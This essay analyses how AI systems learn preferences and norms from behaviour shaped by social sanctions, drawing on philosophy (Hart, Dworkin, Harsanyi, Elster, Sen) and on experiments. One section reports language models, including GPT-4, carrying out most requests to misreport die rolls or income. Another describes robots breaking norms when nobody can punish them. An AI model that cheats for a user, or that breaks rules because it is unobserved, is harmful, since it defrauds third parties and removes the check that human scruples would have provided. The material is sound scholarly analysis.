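Preference learning from pooled ratings is less straightforward, because the developers may never calculate a sum. Suppose the drummer and the three neighbours each compare drumming with silence equally often, choosing by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. A reward model that fits one score to all their ratings gives drumming about -2.3 with the threat and -0.7 without it. The threat lowers the score, which gives the neighbours' objection extra influence. But silence wins even without the threat, because pooled ratings work more like a vote than a sum, and three people who mildly dislike the noise outnumber one who loves drumming. Correcting for fear would therefore not be enough to recover the +4.

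### Dworkin's charge and Hart's reply

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more broadly to adding up preferences. H. L. A. Hart described and criticised his objection in a 1979 essay, reprinted in the collection *Rights* (Nino, 1992). Dworkin distinguishes *personal* preferences, for goods and liberties for oneself, from *external* preferences about what other people should have. He argues that counting external preferences fails to treat people as equals, and calls it a "form of double counting". In his example, some people want a swimming pool to swim in, and others who don't swim support them. Counting the non-swimmers' preferences gives the swimmers' interest more weight than their own preferences would.

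Hart replies that nobody in this example is counted twice. The swimmer has one preference and the disinterested neighbour has another, and ignoring the neighbour's would be "undercounting". Double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable only one. Hart also points to England's 1967 reform of its law on homosexuality, when the external preferences of liberal heterosexuals may well have decided the matter in favour of freedom. He sees no reason for the losing side to complain of unequal treatment.

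If the external preferences are hostile, Hart thinks the charge of double counting fits even less well, since nobody is adding support to anyone else's preference. As he reads Dworkin, the complaint then becomes that the result treats the losers as inferior. Hart answers that this is an objection to what the majority wants rather than to how preferences are counted, and that a defeated minority may simply have had too few supporters. He still thinks some liberties are too important to depend on numbers and need protection from people's personal preferences as well as their external ones.

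Hart is right if the things being counted are preferences, but the result can look different if they are interests. Suppose Alice gives Bob's private utility half the weight of her own, while Bob cares only about himself. Adding their overall utilities gives

(v(A) + 0.5v(B)) + v(B) = v(A) + 1.5v(B)

Each person's preferences enter once, as Hart requires, but Bob's private interests count 1.5 times as much as Alice's. By the same arithmetic, someone with enough enemies could have a negative weight, so that the total would improve when that person suffered. Dworkin's phrase describes this fairly well, but showing that such weights are unfair still takes a moral argument. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality (1994)*, which examines a later version of Dworkin's argument, similarly describes valuing one person's preference twice as a moral inconsistency and leaves the effect on the sum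 as a further question.

The drummer's neighbours who lose sleep have personal preferences, which Dworkin would count. Someone who lives out of earshot but thinks people shouldn't drum at night has an external preference. Dworkin would leave it out, and Hart would count it once. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion, covering antisocial preferences such as malice.

The mediator is wrong whoever is right about this. A planner could accept every external preference on the street and still be wrong to subtract 15 for shunning that won't happen. Hart's defence of the swimming pool is that each preference belongs to a different person. After a truce, nobody suffers the 15, so the planner can't justify subtracting it as someone else's loss.

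Dworkin also thought it would often be impossible in practice to tell how much of a vote reflected external preferences, so he wanted rights to protect the liberties most at risk rather than a way to filter the votes. A planner who can't separate the drummer's taste from the effect of the threat has a similar problem.

### When people would pay for everyone to leave

The street example uses invented numbers, but an experiment on social media has measured how much a valuation can change when other people's behaviour changes too. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students to value four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students' answers could determine what they were paid and whether they had to deactivate their accounts.

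TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave if everyone else stayed, and Instagram users wanted $47. If the researchers also asked the other participants at their university to leave, and some presumably did, these amounts fell to $39 and $37. The average user would pay $24 to have all participating students deactivate TikTok together, and $6 for Instagram. About 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform by this measure.

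Taking a campus where no participant uses the platform as 0, we can combine these averages to compare a user's options:

| Situation for the average current user | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| All participants leave | 0 | 0 |
| The student and everyone else use it | -$24 | -$6 |
| Everyone else uses it, but the student leaves | -$79 | -$53 |

The student stays on TikTok because staying is worth -$24 and leaving while others stay is worth -$79. An observer who saw only the $55 gap might credit TikTok with $55,000 of benefit for every 1,000 users, when those users would pay a total of $24,000 to have it gone for four weeks. This error resembles the mediator's, though it doesn't count anyone's interest twice. The observer takes a value that holds while others carry on as before and uses it to judge a change in what everyone does.

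Being the only one to leave a platform is also different from being shunned. A student who misses a party because the invitation was on Instagram loses something, even though nobody meant to punish them. Bursztyn and colleagues list several possible reasons why non-users suffer, including missing social information and being criticised for not joining in. Only the criticism is a sanction in the sense used here. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist but stayed, 40 percent on TikTok and 76 percent on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason. The experiment shows that other people's behaviour can keep someone on a platform at a large loss to themselves, but it doesn't measure how much people fear punishment. The remedies differ too. Neighbours can end shunning by deciding to stop, but the student stays left out until others also leave or start sending invitations some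 other way.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same research, reports how seriously students took the idea of a mass departure. The researchers told participants that the mass deactivation would go ahead if the team recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants put the chance of this at about 45 percent for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform even more negatively. A general dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones, is also an unlikely explanation, because students put a clearly positive value on map apps in the same kind of experiment. A wish for help with self-control doesn't easily explain the results either, since someone who mainly wanted to quit could have done so alone for much less than $55.

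The direct survey question gave less consistent results. Only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, though 60 percent put a negative value on it in the experiment. For Instagram, 57 percent said they would prefer a world without it, and 46 percent put a negative value on it. Some of the difference may arise because the experiment involved four weeks without an app on campus, while the survey asked about a world without it. The participants were all students, and older users may have less to lose by staying off the platforms.

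Bergstrom's warning applies to these figures too. Some students may have offered money partly because they thought their friends would be happier without TikTok. If so, adding up everyone's offers could count the friends' benefit twice, as happened with the $300 for Alice and Bob. To avoid this, researchers could ask students what the mass departure would be worth to them personally, ignoring its effects on others.

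A mediator on the drummer's street could use the same approach and ask each resident privately what a truce would be worth to them, counting only their own interests. The drummer, who now sits in silence, would pay up to 10 for one. The three neighbours would each want at least 2 to accept the noise, or 6 in all. That leaves a surplus of 4, which did not show up in the log of quiet nights.

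## Whether the preference without the sanction is the one to satisfy

Suppose a learner could find out, as the mediator did, how much of each person's behaviour comes from fear of other people. It would still have to decide whether to act on the preference with the fear or the one without it. Consider three people who face the same numbers:

- The drummer would gain 10 from drumming but expects to lose 15 by being shunned.
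- A woman would gain 10 from a paid job but expects to lose 15 through the disapproval of her neighbours. Most of them privately have no objection to wives working, like most of the men in the Riyadh experiment.
- A landlord would gain 10 from turning away applicants from an ethnic minority he dislikes, but expects to lose 15 through the disapproval of people he knows. He therefore lets his flats to anyone who can pay.

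None of them has scruples, so m = 0 and every total is -5. Adding back the 15 gives +10 each time, but ending the sanctions would affect other people differently in each case. The woman would gain 10, and neighbours who don't mind her working would lose nothing. The drummer would gain 10, and the three neighbours would lose 6 between them. The landlord would gain 10, but a family he turned away might lose 20, in which case ending the sanction would do more harm than good.

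A system acting for these people could satisfy the preference it observes, the preference each person would have without the sanction, or the preference each would endorse on reflection, or it could follow the group's norm.

| What the system serves | Drummer | Woman | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed preference | Silence | Stay at home | Let to everyone |
| Preference without the sanction | Drum | Take a job | Turn the minority away |
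| Preference endorsed on reflection | Unclear | Probably take a job | Depends on the landlord |
| Group's norm | Silence | Stay at home, unless private views count | Let to everyone |

Satisfying the observed preference protects the landlord's applicants but keeps the woman at home, and satisfying the preference without the sanction does the reverse. Following the group's norm would mostly lead to the same results as following observed behaviour, because people behaved that way for fear of breaking the norm.

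The applicants' protection also depends on where they live. Where people shun landlords who *accept* minority tenants, a landlord with no prejudice may turn applicants away out of fear. The observed preference and the norm would then both favour exclusion, and only the preference without the sanction would favour letting the flat to them. Since neither preference reliably leads to the better result, several philosophers and economists have looked for a further test.

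### Correcting mistakes and excluding malice

Harsanyi's utilitarianism starts from a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that the ultimate test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants. He thought it makes sense to say that people want something bad for them only if it conflicts with their own preferences at some deeper level. He therefore distinguished *manifest* preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. In his view, a society should add up true preferences.

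Harsanyi's test corrects mistaken fears of sanction but doesn't remove the sanctions themselves. The woman overestimates her neighbours' disapproval. If the real chance of it is a fifth of what she thinks, the expected sanction is 3, her total is 10 - 3 = 7, and her true preference is to take the job. But the drummer is right about the neighbours, so full information leaves the drummer's total at -5. Full information wouldn't help the woman either if her neighbours privately approved of her working but would scold her anyway to look respectable.

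Information might also change the landlord's mind if he dislikes minority tenants only because he wrongly believes they damage flats. If he simply dislikes them, he might keep his preference however much he learned. Harsanyi's second step, which covers some such cases, is for society to ignore preferences that come from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argued that our obligations to help other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of ill will. The person who has such preferences remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

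The same step applies to people who enforce norms. The drummer's neighbours want to sleep, and that preference counts. If they also want the drummer to suffer for keeping them awake, that wish looks like resentment and wouldn't count.

The main objection is that the second step brings in a moral standard that doesn't come from anyone's preferences. Harsanyi could reply that preference autonomy determines what is good for the landlord, while the exclusion determines what other people owe him. That is consistent, but somebody has to decide which preferences are antisocial, and that can't be determined from the landlord's choices. The landlord may wish minority families well as long as they live somewhere else, and it is unclear whether that counts as malice. Harsanyi had no general criterion. He admired the philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests,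 but noted that Nelson hadn't offered a clear way to tell them apart.

### Filtering preferences before adding them up

The political theorist Robert Goodin tried to find grounds for ignoring a preference within the person's own preferences. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Policy should respect what people want.
2. What people want includes more than a ranking of options. It also includes their reasons, their other wants, and their wishes about what to want.
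3. A particular preference can conflict with these.
4. Ignoring that preference can therefore be a way of respecting what the person wants overall.

Goodin called this *laundering* preferences. A smoker's repeated attempts to quit are better evidence of a deeper preference than the next cigarette is. A landlord who wishes he weren't prejudiced would presumably be glad if a system ignored his prejudice. People may also agree to stop meddling in one another's lives if everyone else does. For example, a trumpet player might stop objecting to a neighbour's drums if no one objected to the trumpet.

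Most liberal societies handle ugly preferences with rights, which block certain outcomes however many people want them. Goodin preferred to exclude such preferences from the calculation. He argued that counting a wish to degrade someone disrespects that person, even if the wish is outvoted. On this view, the landlord's dislike shouldn't count against the applicants at all, even if their need for a home would outweigh it.

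It can be hard to decide where such a filter should apply. In discussing laundering in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) lists personal preferences based on external preferences as a separate category. The drummer's wish not to be shunned seems to belong there. It concerns the drummer's own life but exists only because others have wishes about how the drummer should behave.

Goodin's argument is weakest against people who are comfortable with their ugly preferences. He argued that humiliating a person satisfies a sadist more than kicking a dog only because society gives the person a higher standing, so even the sadist implicitly wants others to respect the victim's dignity. But a sadist could want society to respect the victim in general and still want an exception for himself. The landlord's preference doesn't depend on the applicants' standing, since he only wants them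 to live elsewhere. Goodin acknowledged that principled malevolence could survive self-censorship, and that policy-makers might eventually need ideals that don't come from preferences.

It is also unclear why a wish about what to want should override a stronger wish to do something else. If only strength mattered, the smoker's craving might take priority. Goodin's answer relied on people's self-image and self-respect. That is plausible for the smoker, but it could equally support satisfying the prejudice of a landlord who is proud of it.

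Goodin thought people already launder their own preferences when they make decisions together. Anthropologists studying village meetings in Thailand found that villagers often voted differently on public works from how they had said they would, and gave more weight to the community as discussion went on. Goodin saw this as people setting their private interests aside. Kuran would ask how they would have voted in a secret ballot, because some may only have been afraid of looking selfish.

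### Learning not to want what one can't have

Harsanyi and Goodin mostly start from the wants people already have. The social theorist Jon Elster asked how people came to have them. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only present wants would find no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, although the fox dislikes them only because it can't have them. Elster called wants formed this way *adaptive preferences*.

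Elster's argument has three main premises. People sometimes adjust their wants to their options through a process they neither choose nor notice. Satisfaction from this kind of resignation can feel just like satisfaction from getting what one independently wanted. But the difference matters morally, because people's autonomy matters as well as their satisfaction. He concluded that to judge whether an arrangement is just, we need to know the history of people's preferences as well as what they prefer now.

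Elster distinguished adaptation from several similar processes. People who learn from experience usually keep their new preference when they return to their old situation, whereas people who have adapted tend to change back. People can also deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and Elster thought the resulting preferences could be autonomous. He proposed a condition for telling this training apart from adaptation. If someone prefers x to y with one set of options, they shouldn't prefer y to x just because the set has changed. They may become indifferent between the two, but a reversal is suspicious.

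Suppose the woman once preferred a job to staying at home and now, after years under the norm, prefers staying at home. Her ranking has reversed, so she fails Elster's condition. A learner would have to apply the condition to v + m, the preference without the sanction, because her observed preference would also reverse, from +10 to -5, if her taste had stayed the same and she had only come to fear the sanction.

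Removing the norm might not make women more satisfied. In a hypothetical town, 100 women who have adapted to staying at home each have a satisfaction of 5, for a total of 500. The norm then disappears, and all of them come to want jobs. Twenty find one and rise to 10, while the other 80 are frustrated and fall to 2, so the total drops to 200 + 160 = 360. A planner who wanted to maximize total satisfaction would bring the norm back. Elster considered a similar possibility for the Industrial Revolution, which may have raised people's wants faster than their means of satisfying them. He argued that a gain in autonomy can outweigh a loss in satisfaction.

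Better opportunities may bring more frustration. A study of American soldiers found more frustration over promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that better chances had raised soldiers' hopes too far. Elster suggested that better chances might also have released soldiers from resignation. The correlation fits both explanations.

Elster admitted that he couldn't define an autonomous want. He could list ways in which wants fail to be autonomous, but he couldn't say that a want was autonomous just because it avoided them all. On Elster's account, if years of letting to everyone lead the landlord to stop minding who his tenants are, his tolerance may be as adaptive as the fox's dislike of grapes. Yet few people would want to restore his prejudice to make his wants more autonomous.

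Another objection is that calling a preference adaptive can be insulting. A review of the philosopher Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes her view that oppressed people often make reasonable choices among poor options. She faults preferences for not leading to flourishing lives, rather than for lacking autonomy. This avoids treating oppressed people as dupes, but it requires an account of flourishing that doesn't simply repeat what they want, and Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy was meant to avoid needing such an account.

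### Acting against one's own interests

So far, removing the sanction has meant keeping private taste and conscience, v + m. *Rational Fools*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1977), gives a reason to be careful with that sum. Sen distinguished three kinds of motive: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment (Peter and Schmid, 2005, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*).

If the landlord lets a flat to a minority family because they pay well, he acts from self-interest. If he does it because their homelessness would upset him, he acts from sympathy, since their welfare affects his own. If he would be happier turning them away but lets them have the flat because he thinks refusing would be wrong, he acts from commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes commitment as choosing an outcome that one doesn't subjectively prefer.

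Sen argues that a single ranking can't reliably describe both what people choose and how well off they are, though economists use one for both. People sometimes act from commitment, so what they choose may not be what is best for them.

Suppose the landlord would gain 10 from turning a family away, expects no disapproval, and has a commitment to fairness with a weight of m = -15. His total is 10 - 15 = -5, the same as when he was afraid. If m were a feeling of guilt, turning the family away would leave him 5 units worse off overall. If m is a commitment, -5 still predicts his choice, but he might feel 10 units better after turning them away. A system that aimed only at his welfare would then help him do something he has decided not to do. That seems wrong even before considering the family, because the decision is his own and no one is threatening him.

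Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees with Sen that a record of choices doesn't capture everything that influences people. But he objects to having several notions of preference, and would keep one and analyse what determines it. The formula U = v + m - qs is closer to Hausman's approach because it has one total with several sources. How a learner uses that total matters more than which vocabulary we choose. On either view, treating -5 as a measure of how the landlord feels would be a mistake.

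### No baseline outside society

A more general objection to subtracting social pressure to find a person's own preference is that past enforcement may have shaped that preference too. The experiments on habits and carry-over suggest that enforcement can shape tastes and consciences. The preference without the sanction is supposed to have special authority because other people's enforcement didn't shape it, so a consistent learner would have to subtract past enforcement as well. It would also have to subtract the upbringing that made the person responsive to enforcement and the customs that shaped the parents, which may leave nobody with preferences to satisfy.

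A second woman's family taught her from childhood that wives don't work. Her taste for a job is v = 5, her scruple against it is m = -10, and she expects no sanction. Her total is therefore -5 with no sanction to remove, and removing the scruple would raise it to +5. But if she had grown up elsewhere, her taste for a job might have been 0 or 20, and there is no obvious reason to choose one imaginary childhood over another.

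It is still reasonable to ask what the drummer would do after a truce. But the argument undermines the claim that the answer deserves priority because it is untouched by society. A system that acts on the answer needs another reason, such as that the benefit to the drummer outweighs the harm to the neighbours.

A preference also isn't suspect just because enforcement helped produce it. Many children learn multiplication tables from teachers who punish mistakes, and the tables are still correct. A conviction about work or noise is harder to check independently than multiplication, but the example shows that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether the person should keep it.

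One way to stop the regress is to look at people's options instead of the causes of their wants. *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (Terlazzo, 2016) places requirements on the options available to a person rather than on the one she prefers. On this approach, it matters most whether the second woman could take a decent job if she wanted to. If she could and still prefers to stay at home, nobody has to tell her that her preference isn't really hers. If she couldn't, her lack of options should be put right whatever she says she wants. The difficulty is then deciding which options people should have. A landlord can't reasonably complain that he lacks the option of excluding a minority, but that judgement comes from a view about fairness rather than from his preferences.

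### What reflection can add

People could also reflect on their own preferences. The second woman might learn how her family came to hold its view, talk to women who work, and try a job for a year. Elster thought policies could let people try a way of life without committing them to it, although constantly moving people between ways of life might leave them better informed but with "less character". If she still wanted to work after returning home, her new preference would look like the result of learning, but if she preferred whichever life she was living at the time, she might only be adapting.

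But she would have to reflect using her existing values, which came from somewhere too. Other people may also influence the result. If the drummer reflects aloud at a residents' meeting, for example, she faces the same audience as before. Elster made this point about the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who hoped that rational public discussion would lead people to agree about the common good. Members of a minority may adopt the majority's view just to escape the discomfort of disagreeing, so even sincere agreement can come from conformity.

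A judgement reached by reflection is therefore socially formed, but it can still improve on the one it replaces. The first woman can discover that she has misjudged her neighbours. The landlord can discover that his beliefs about minority tenants are false, or that he wouldn't accept his own reasons if someone used them against him. People can recognise these errors by relying on other beliefs and values they learned from society, so they don't need a standpoint outside it.

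Reflection can't guarantee a good answer. A well-informed and consistent landlord might still want to turn the family away, and any reason for the system to refuse would then have to come from somewhere other than him. Reflection also doesn't produce a number that a learner can simply read off, because someone has to choose what information to give, how long to allow and who should be present, and each choice may affect the result.

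### Judging the sanction instead

A planner could ask whether the sanction itself is worth having, instead of looking for each person's real preference. Harsanyi offered a way to do this by imagining someone choosing between two social systems, with an equal chance of ending up in any position in either. He argued that a rational person would choose the system with the higher average utility.

On the drummer's street, everyone scores 0 under the threat of shunning. If the neighbours tolerated drumming, the four residents would average (10 - 2 - 2 - 2)/4 = 1, so the chooser would prefer tolerance. In the first woman's town, she would gain 10 and nobody would lose, so the chooser would end the disapproval of working wives. For the landlord and one family, ending the disapproval would change the average by (10 - 20)/2 = -5, so the chooser would keep it. The test gives a sensible answer in all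 three cases, even though the three people have the same learned score.

The test can still go wrong if prejudice is common. If nine tenants would each gain 2 from keeping the family out, the total becomes 10 + 18 - 20 = 8, and the chooser would let the landlord discriminate. Harsanyi could exclude the landlord's and tenants' preferences as antisocial, but he would again need the criterion he lacked. The second woman causes a different problem. Her total is -5 with or without disapproval, so by this test she would not benefit if the disapproval ended. The test also leaves open whether her upbringing gave her a fair chance to want anything else.

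The calculation also needs information that a learned score of -5 for each person doesn't provide, including what the neighbours, the family and the other tenants stand to gain or lose.

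## Using learned preferences where enforcement differs

A score of -5 for drumming may be accurate on one street, but an AI system can act on it where nobody shuns drummers. Suppose two companies train household robots on the log of the drummer's quiet nights. One company treats the whole -5 as taste. The other has good evidence about the neighbours and correctly splits the score into a taste of 10 and an expected sanction of 15.

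The table shows what each robot does on the old street, in a soundproof building, and when the drummer wants a robot to record a drum part overnight. The recording is also worth 10 to the drummer. The neighbours can't shun a robot or tell whose it is.

| Situation | Robot that learned -5 as taste | Robot that learned 10 - 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Drummer plays on the old street | -5, quiet | 10 - 15 = -5, quiet |
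| Drummer plays in a soundproof building | -5, quiet | 10 - 0 = 10, drums |
| Robot plays on the old street | -5, quiet | 10 - 0 = 10, drums |

In the soundproof building, the drummer loses 10 a night because the robot learned a preference for quiet, and nobody benefits. On the old street, the other robot plays loudly enough to wake ten households. If the drummer gains 10 and each household loses 2, the total is 10 - 20 = -10.

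The second company was right about the drummer. But the expected sanction of 15 was the only part of the drummer's data that reflected the neighbours' wish to sleep. Removing it recovers the drummer's taste and leaves the neighbours out of the calculation.

Enforcement can also change while a robot stays where it is. Suppose the log covers 150 nights, with drumming on one of them, and the neighbours then decide they don't mind the noise. The drummer now plays every night. A robot that gives all nights equal weight will need another 149 nights before drumming makes up more than half of its record. If the robot controls the practice room and locks it at night, the drummer can't play and the record will never change.

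A norm that becomes stricter is easier to notice than one that relaxes. A robot trained when the neighbours tolerated drumming will drum after they stop tolerating it, and they will complain. If the norm relaxes instead, a robot trained under the stricter norm will stay quiet. Only the drummer has a reason to object to that, and the drummer may not know that the neighbours have stopped caring.

### When a machine acts for a person

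Delegating a task can also change what people ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked participants to report ten die rolls and paid them by the number reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a machine through one of three interfaces:

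- **Rules.** The participant specified which number to report for each possible roll.
- **Training data.** The participant chose an example dataset in which the reports were honest, sometimes inflated or always six.
- **Goal.** The participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The first study had 597 participants. The second had 801, who could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The two studies gave very similar results. The values in the last column of the table come from the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, with honesty and cheating as the two options.

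| How participants reported | Honest participants | Learned score for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% | +2.9 |
| Rules | about 75% | +1.1 |
| Training data | about 50% | 0 |
| Goal | about 15% | -1.7 |

Training on the first row would produce a model in which people strongly prefer honesty to a few extra cents, and training on the last row would produce the opposite. The first study randomly assigned participants to the interfaces, so a difference in character can't explain the gap.

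Someone turning the dial at random would usually request some cheating, because only one of its seven positions is for complete accuracy. But random choice would put only 14 percent of people at the profit end. Between a third and a half of participants cheated as much as they could, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

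The payment depended only on the reported numbers, so cheating carried no financial penalty under any interface. Köbis and colleagues think a vague instruction makes cheating morally easier, because people can get a dishonest result without spelling it out. The reluctance it reduces could come from conscience (m) or from fear of what the researchers would think (part of qs). The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions, but the answers had no clear interpretation. Either way, a person's reluctance to cheat seems to depend on how they would have to do it as well as on the result.

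Further experiments compared human and machine agents that received written instructions. In the die-roll task, people didn't clearly ask machines for more cheating than they asked of other people. The agents differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents carried out 42 percent of fully dishonest requests, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4. In a task where participants could under-report their income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross, the figures were 26 percent for human agents and 61 percent for GPT-4. The human agents who refused gave up a bonus.

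Köbis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and they often complied too. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but they do show that handing a task to a machine can remove a check a human agent's scruples would have provided. Adding a warning to the instructions helped. The most effective warning explicitly prohibited misreporting in that task, while a general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less.

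### Contracts that rely on outside norms

A ban on misreporting die rolls won't stop a robot from drumming at night, and nobody can write a ban for every case. In 2019, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared this problem to incomplete contracts. People who draw up a contract can't foresee every situation, can't always work out what would be best in those they do foresee, and can't put everything they want into words. They rely on outside norms and laws to fill the gaps.

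A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute develops this argument through the example of an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. The retailer tells the agent to consider price, quality and reliability. A supplier with a record of late deliveries then offers to file a false safety report about the retailer's main competitor in return for a new contract. The instructions don't forbid accepting, but a human buyer would know to refuse.

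Outside norms also have gaps. For instance, people may disagree about whether an electronic kit with a faint thud counts as drumming. The paper therefore gives an important role to what it calls classification institutions, which settle what a group treats as punishable. A court is one example, and gossip among neighbours can do the same informally. The paper proposes new institutions of this kind that AI systems could consult while they work. On the drummer's street, a residents' panel could run a service that robots check to find out whether drumming is allowed that night. If the panel changed the rule, robots could follow the new one without retraining.

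Hadfield distinguishes *normative competence*, the ability to detect sanctions, work out what provoked them and adjust one's behaviour, from *normative compliance*, which means keeping to a community's rules even when a breach would probably go unpunished. The robot that can't be shunned could be perfectly competent and still drum all night, because it correctly predicts that nobody will punish it.

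The paper measures competence by comparing an agent with one that already knows the local norms. Suppose a drummer moves to a new street for 30 nights. The street is equally likely to be tolerant, where each night of drumming is worth 10, or strict, where it is worth -5. A drummer who already knew the street's norms would earn 300 on a tolerant street and 0 on a strict one by staying quiet, or 150 on average. If the only way to find out is to drum once, a newcomer earns 300 or -5, or 147.5 on average. The shortfall of 2.5 comes from learning the rule by breaking it, and the newcomer could avoid it by watching someone else get shunned.

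The measure of compliance counts punishable acts even when nobody punishes them. A robot that drums unnoticed on the strict street for 30 nights loses nothing on the measure of competence but has 30 violations on that of compliance. The paper compares this standard to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer whose judgement matters to a moral person even when nobody else is looking.

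The paper also argues that AI agents should help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with businesses that break the law. Otherwise, replacing people with machines could weaken enforcement for everyone. Suppose half the drummer's neighbours let AI assistants handle their social arrangements, and the assistants never shun anybody. If this halves the drummer's expected sanction to 7.5, drumming becomes worth 2.5 and the drummer starts to play. A learner trained before the assistants arrived would then be wrong about the drummer, partly because of other AI systems.

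### What silly rules are good for

Some norms have no obvious purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called these "silly rules" in 2019 and argued that they can still be useful as signals of enforcement. People may break an important rule too rarely for newcomers to learn whether anybody enforces it. If people often break a harmless rule, newcomers have more chances to see whether the group enforces its rules.

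For example, neighbours might expect one another to put their bins out with the handles facing the road. On a street that strictly enforces its norms, they always scold someone who gets this wrong, but on a lax street they do so one time in five. If a newcomer starts with even odds and sees three breaches that all lead to scoldings, they should put the odds of a strict street at 125 to 1, since (1/0.2)³ = 125. The newcomer has then learned something about the risk of drumming, even if nobody has drummed.

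This works only if people who enforce one rule also tend to enforce the other. People who are fussy about bins may not care about noise. But a designer who removed every pointless rule from the training data, on the grounds that it reflects nobody's real interests, could lose useful evidence about which other rules people enforce.

### Agents that learn norms from others

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes artificial agents that learn what their group punishes. In one game, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of each colour grow faster the more of that colour there are, so everyone gains if the group settles on one colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could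 spend eating.

Agents can express disapproval by zapping one another with a beam. A single zap freezes the target for a while, and a second zap soon afterwards makes it lose 10 points. All agents can see every zap and every occasion when someone could have zapped but didn't. Each agent trains a classifier on these events to predict what the group will punish. The agent gets a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty for zapping when it doesn't.

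With the classifiers' bonuses, groups became better at settling on one colour and earned more, even after subtracting the cost of punishment. But they sometimes settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If early, mostly random zapping favoured blue, the classifiers learned that pattern and the agents then reinforced it.

The designers stopped the classifiers from learning partway through training. In a related game about cleaning up pollution, groups whose classifiers kept learning did well early on and then declined. Vinitsky and colleagues weren't certain why, but one possibility is that once agents stopped committing an offence, the classifiers received no new examples of it being punished and stopped classifying it as an offence. A robot that keeps learning on the drummer's street could likewise lose the information that the neighbours shun drummers if nobody drums for years, while a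 robot that stops learning won't detect when the neighbours become tolerant.

The Bayesian learner built by Oldenburg and Tan avoids some of this by learning explicit rules. It assumes that the people it watches share a set of norms, so it can learn from behaviour that seems to go against their own interests, without seeing a sanction. It subtracts a cost for breaking any rule it believes in. In a simplified form, the value of an action is

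own reward - (probability that the rule exists) × (cost of breaking it)

Suppose the recording robot is 70 percent sure of a rule against noise that neighbours can hear at night, and its designers set a penalty of 20 for breaking it. Drumming on the street is worth 10 - 0.7 × 20 = -4, so the robot stays quiet even though nobody can shun it. In a soundproof room it breaks no rule, so drumming is worth 10. The robot gets all three situations in the first table right. But it had to learn the correct rule first, and this method also accepted many false ones.

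This learner picked up most norms within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learned from sanctions by trial and error needed millions. In another experiment, newcomers replaced agents that died. A ban on picking too many apples persisted even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties specific to certain roles, such as cleaning the river, faded even with lifespans of 600 steps, because newcomers had fewer chances to see anyone perform them.

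These agents could keep a norm going without punishment because their designers made them want to comply. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), however, defines a behaviour as normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A pattern is conventional if people repeat it because of precedent, and generic if it holds among strangers as well as within a family or group of friends. For example, a street has a norm against drumming if anyone there would scold any drummer because that is what people there do, but not if two friends have merely agreed to scold each other for it.

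In Bicchieri's account, by contrast, people's expectations make a rule a norm, and punishment is optional. A rule that everyone follows and nobody enforces could be a norm for Bicchieri but not for Leibo and colleagues. Their definition makes norms easier for a machine to detect, since it can watch for approval and disapproval. But the definition is awkward for a rule enforced so effectively that nobody has broken it for years, because the pattern of sanctioning then exists only as what people would do if someone broke it.

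Leibo and colleagues also object to thinking of a good society as one whose members share the same goals. In their view, people live together despite lasting disagreement because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. The later version, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, treats a sanction mainly as information. When someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved badly, the friend learns what people expect of a prime minister, even though the remark doesn't punish the prime minister. The paper conjectures that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms by observing such reactions.

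### A test with hidden norms

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether current AI agents can do this. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing shop, where other agents follow fixed scripts. It has a simple task with two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community has a hidden norm, and nothing physically stops the newcomer from breaking it. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red X visible to everyone appears on that agent for one step.

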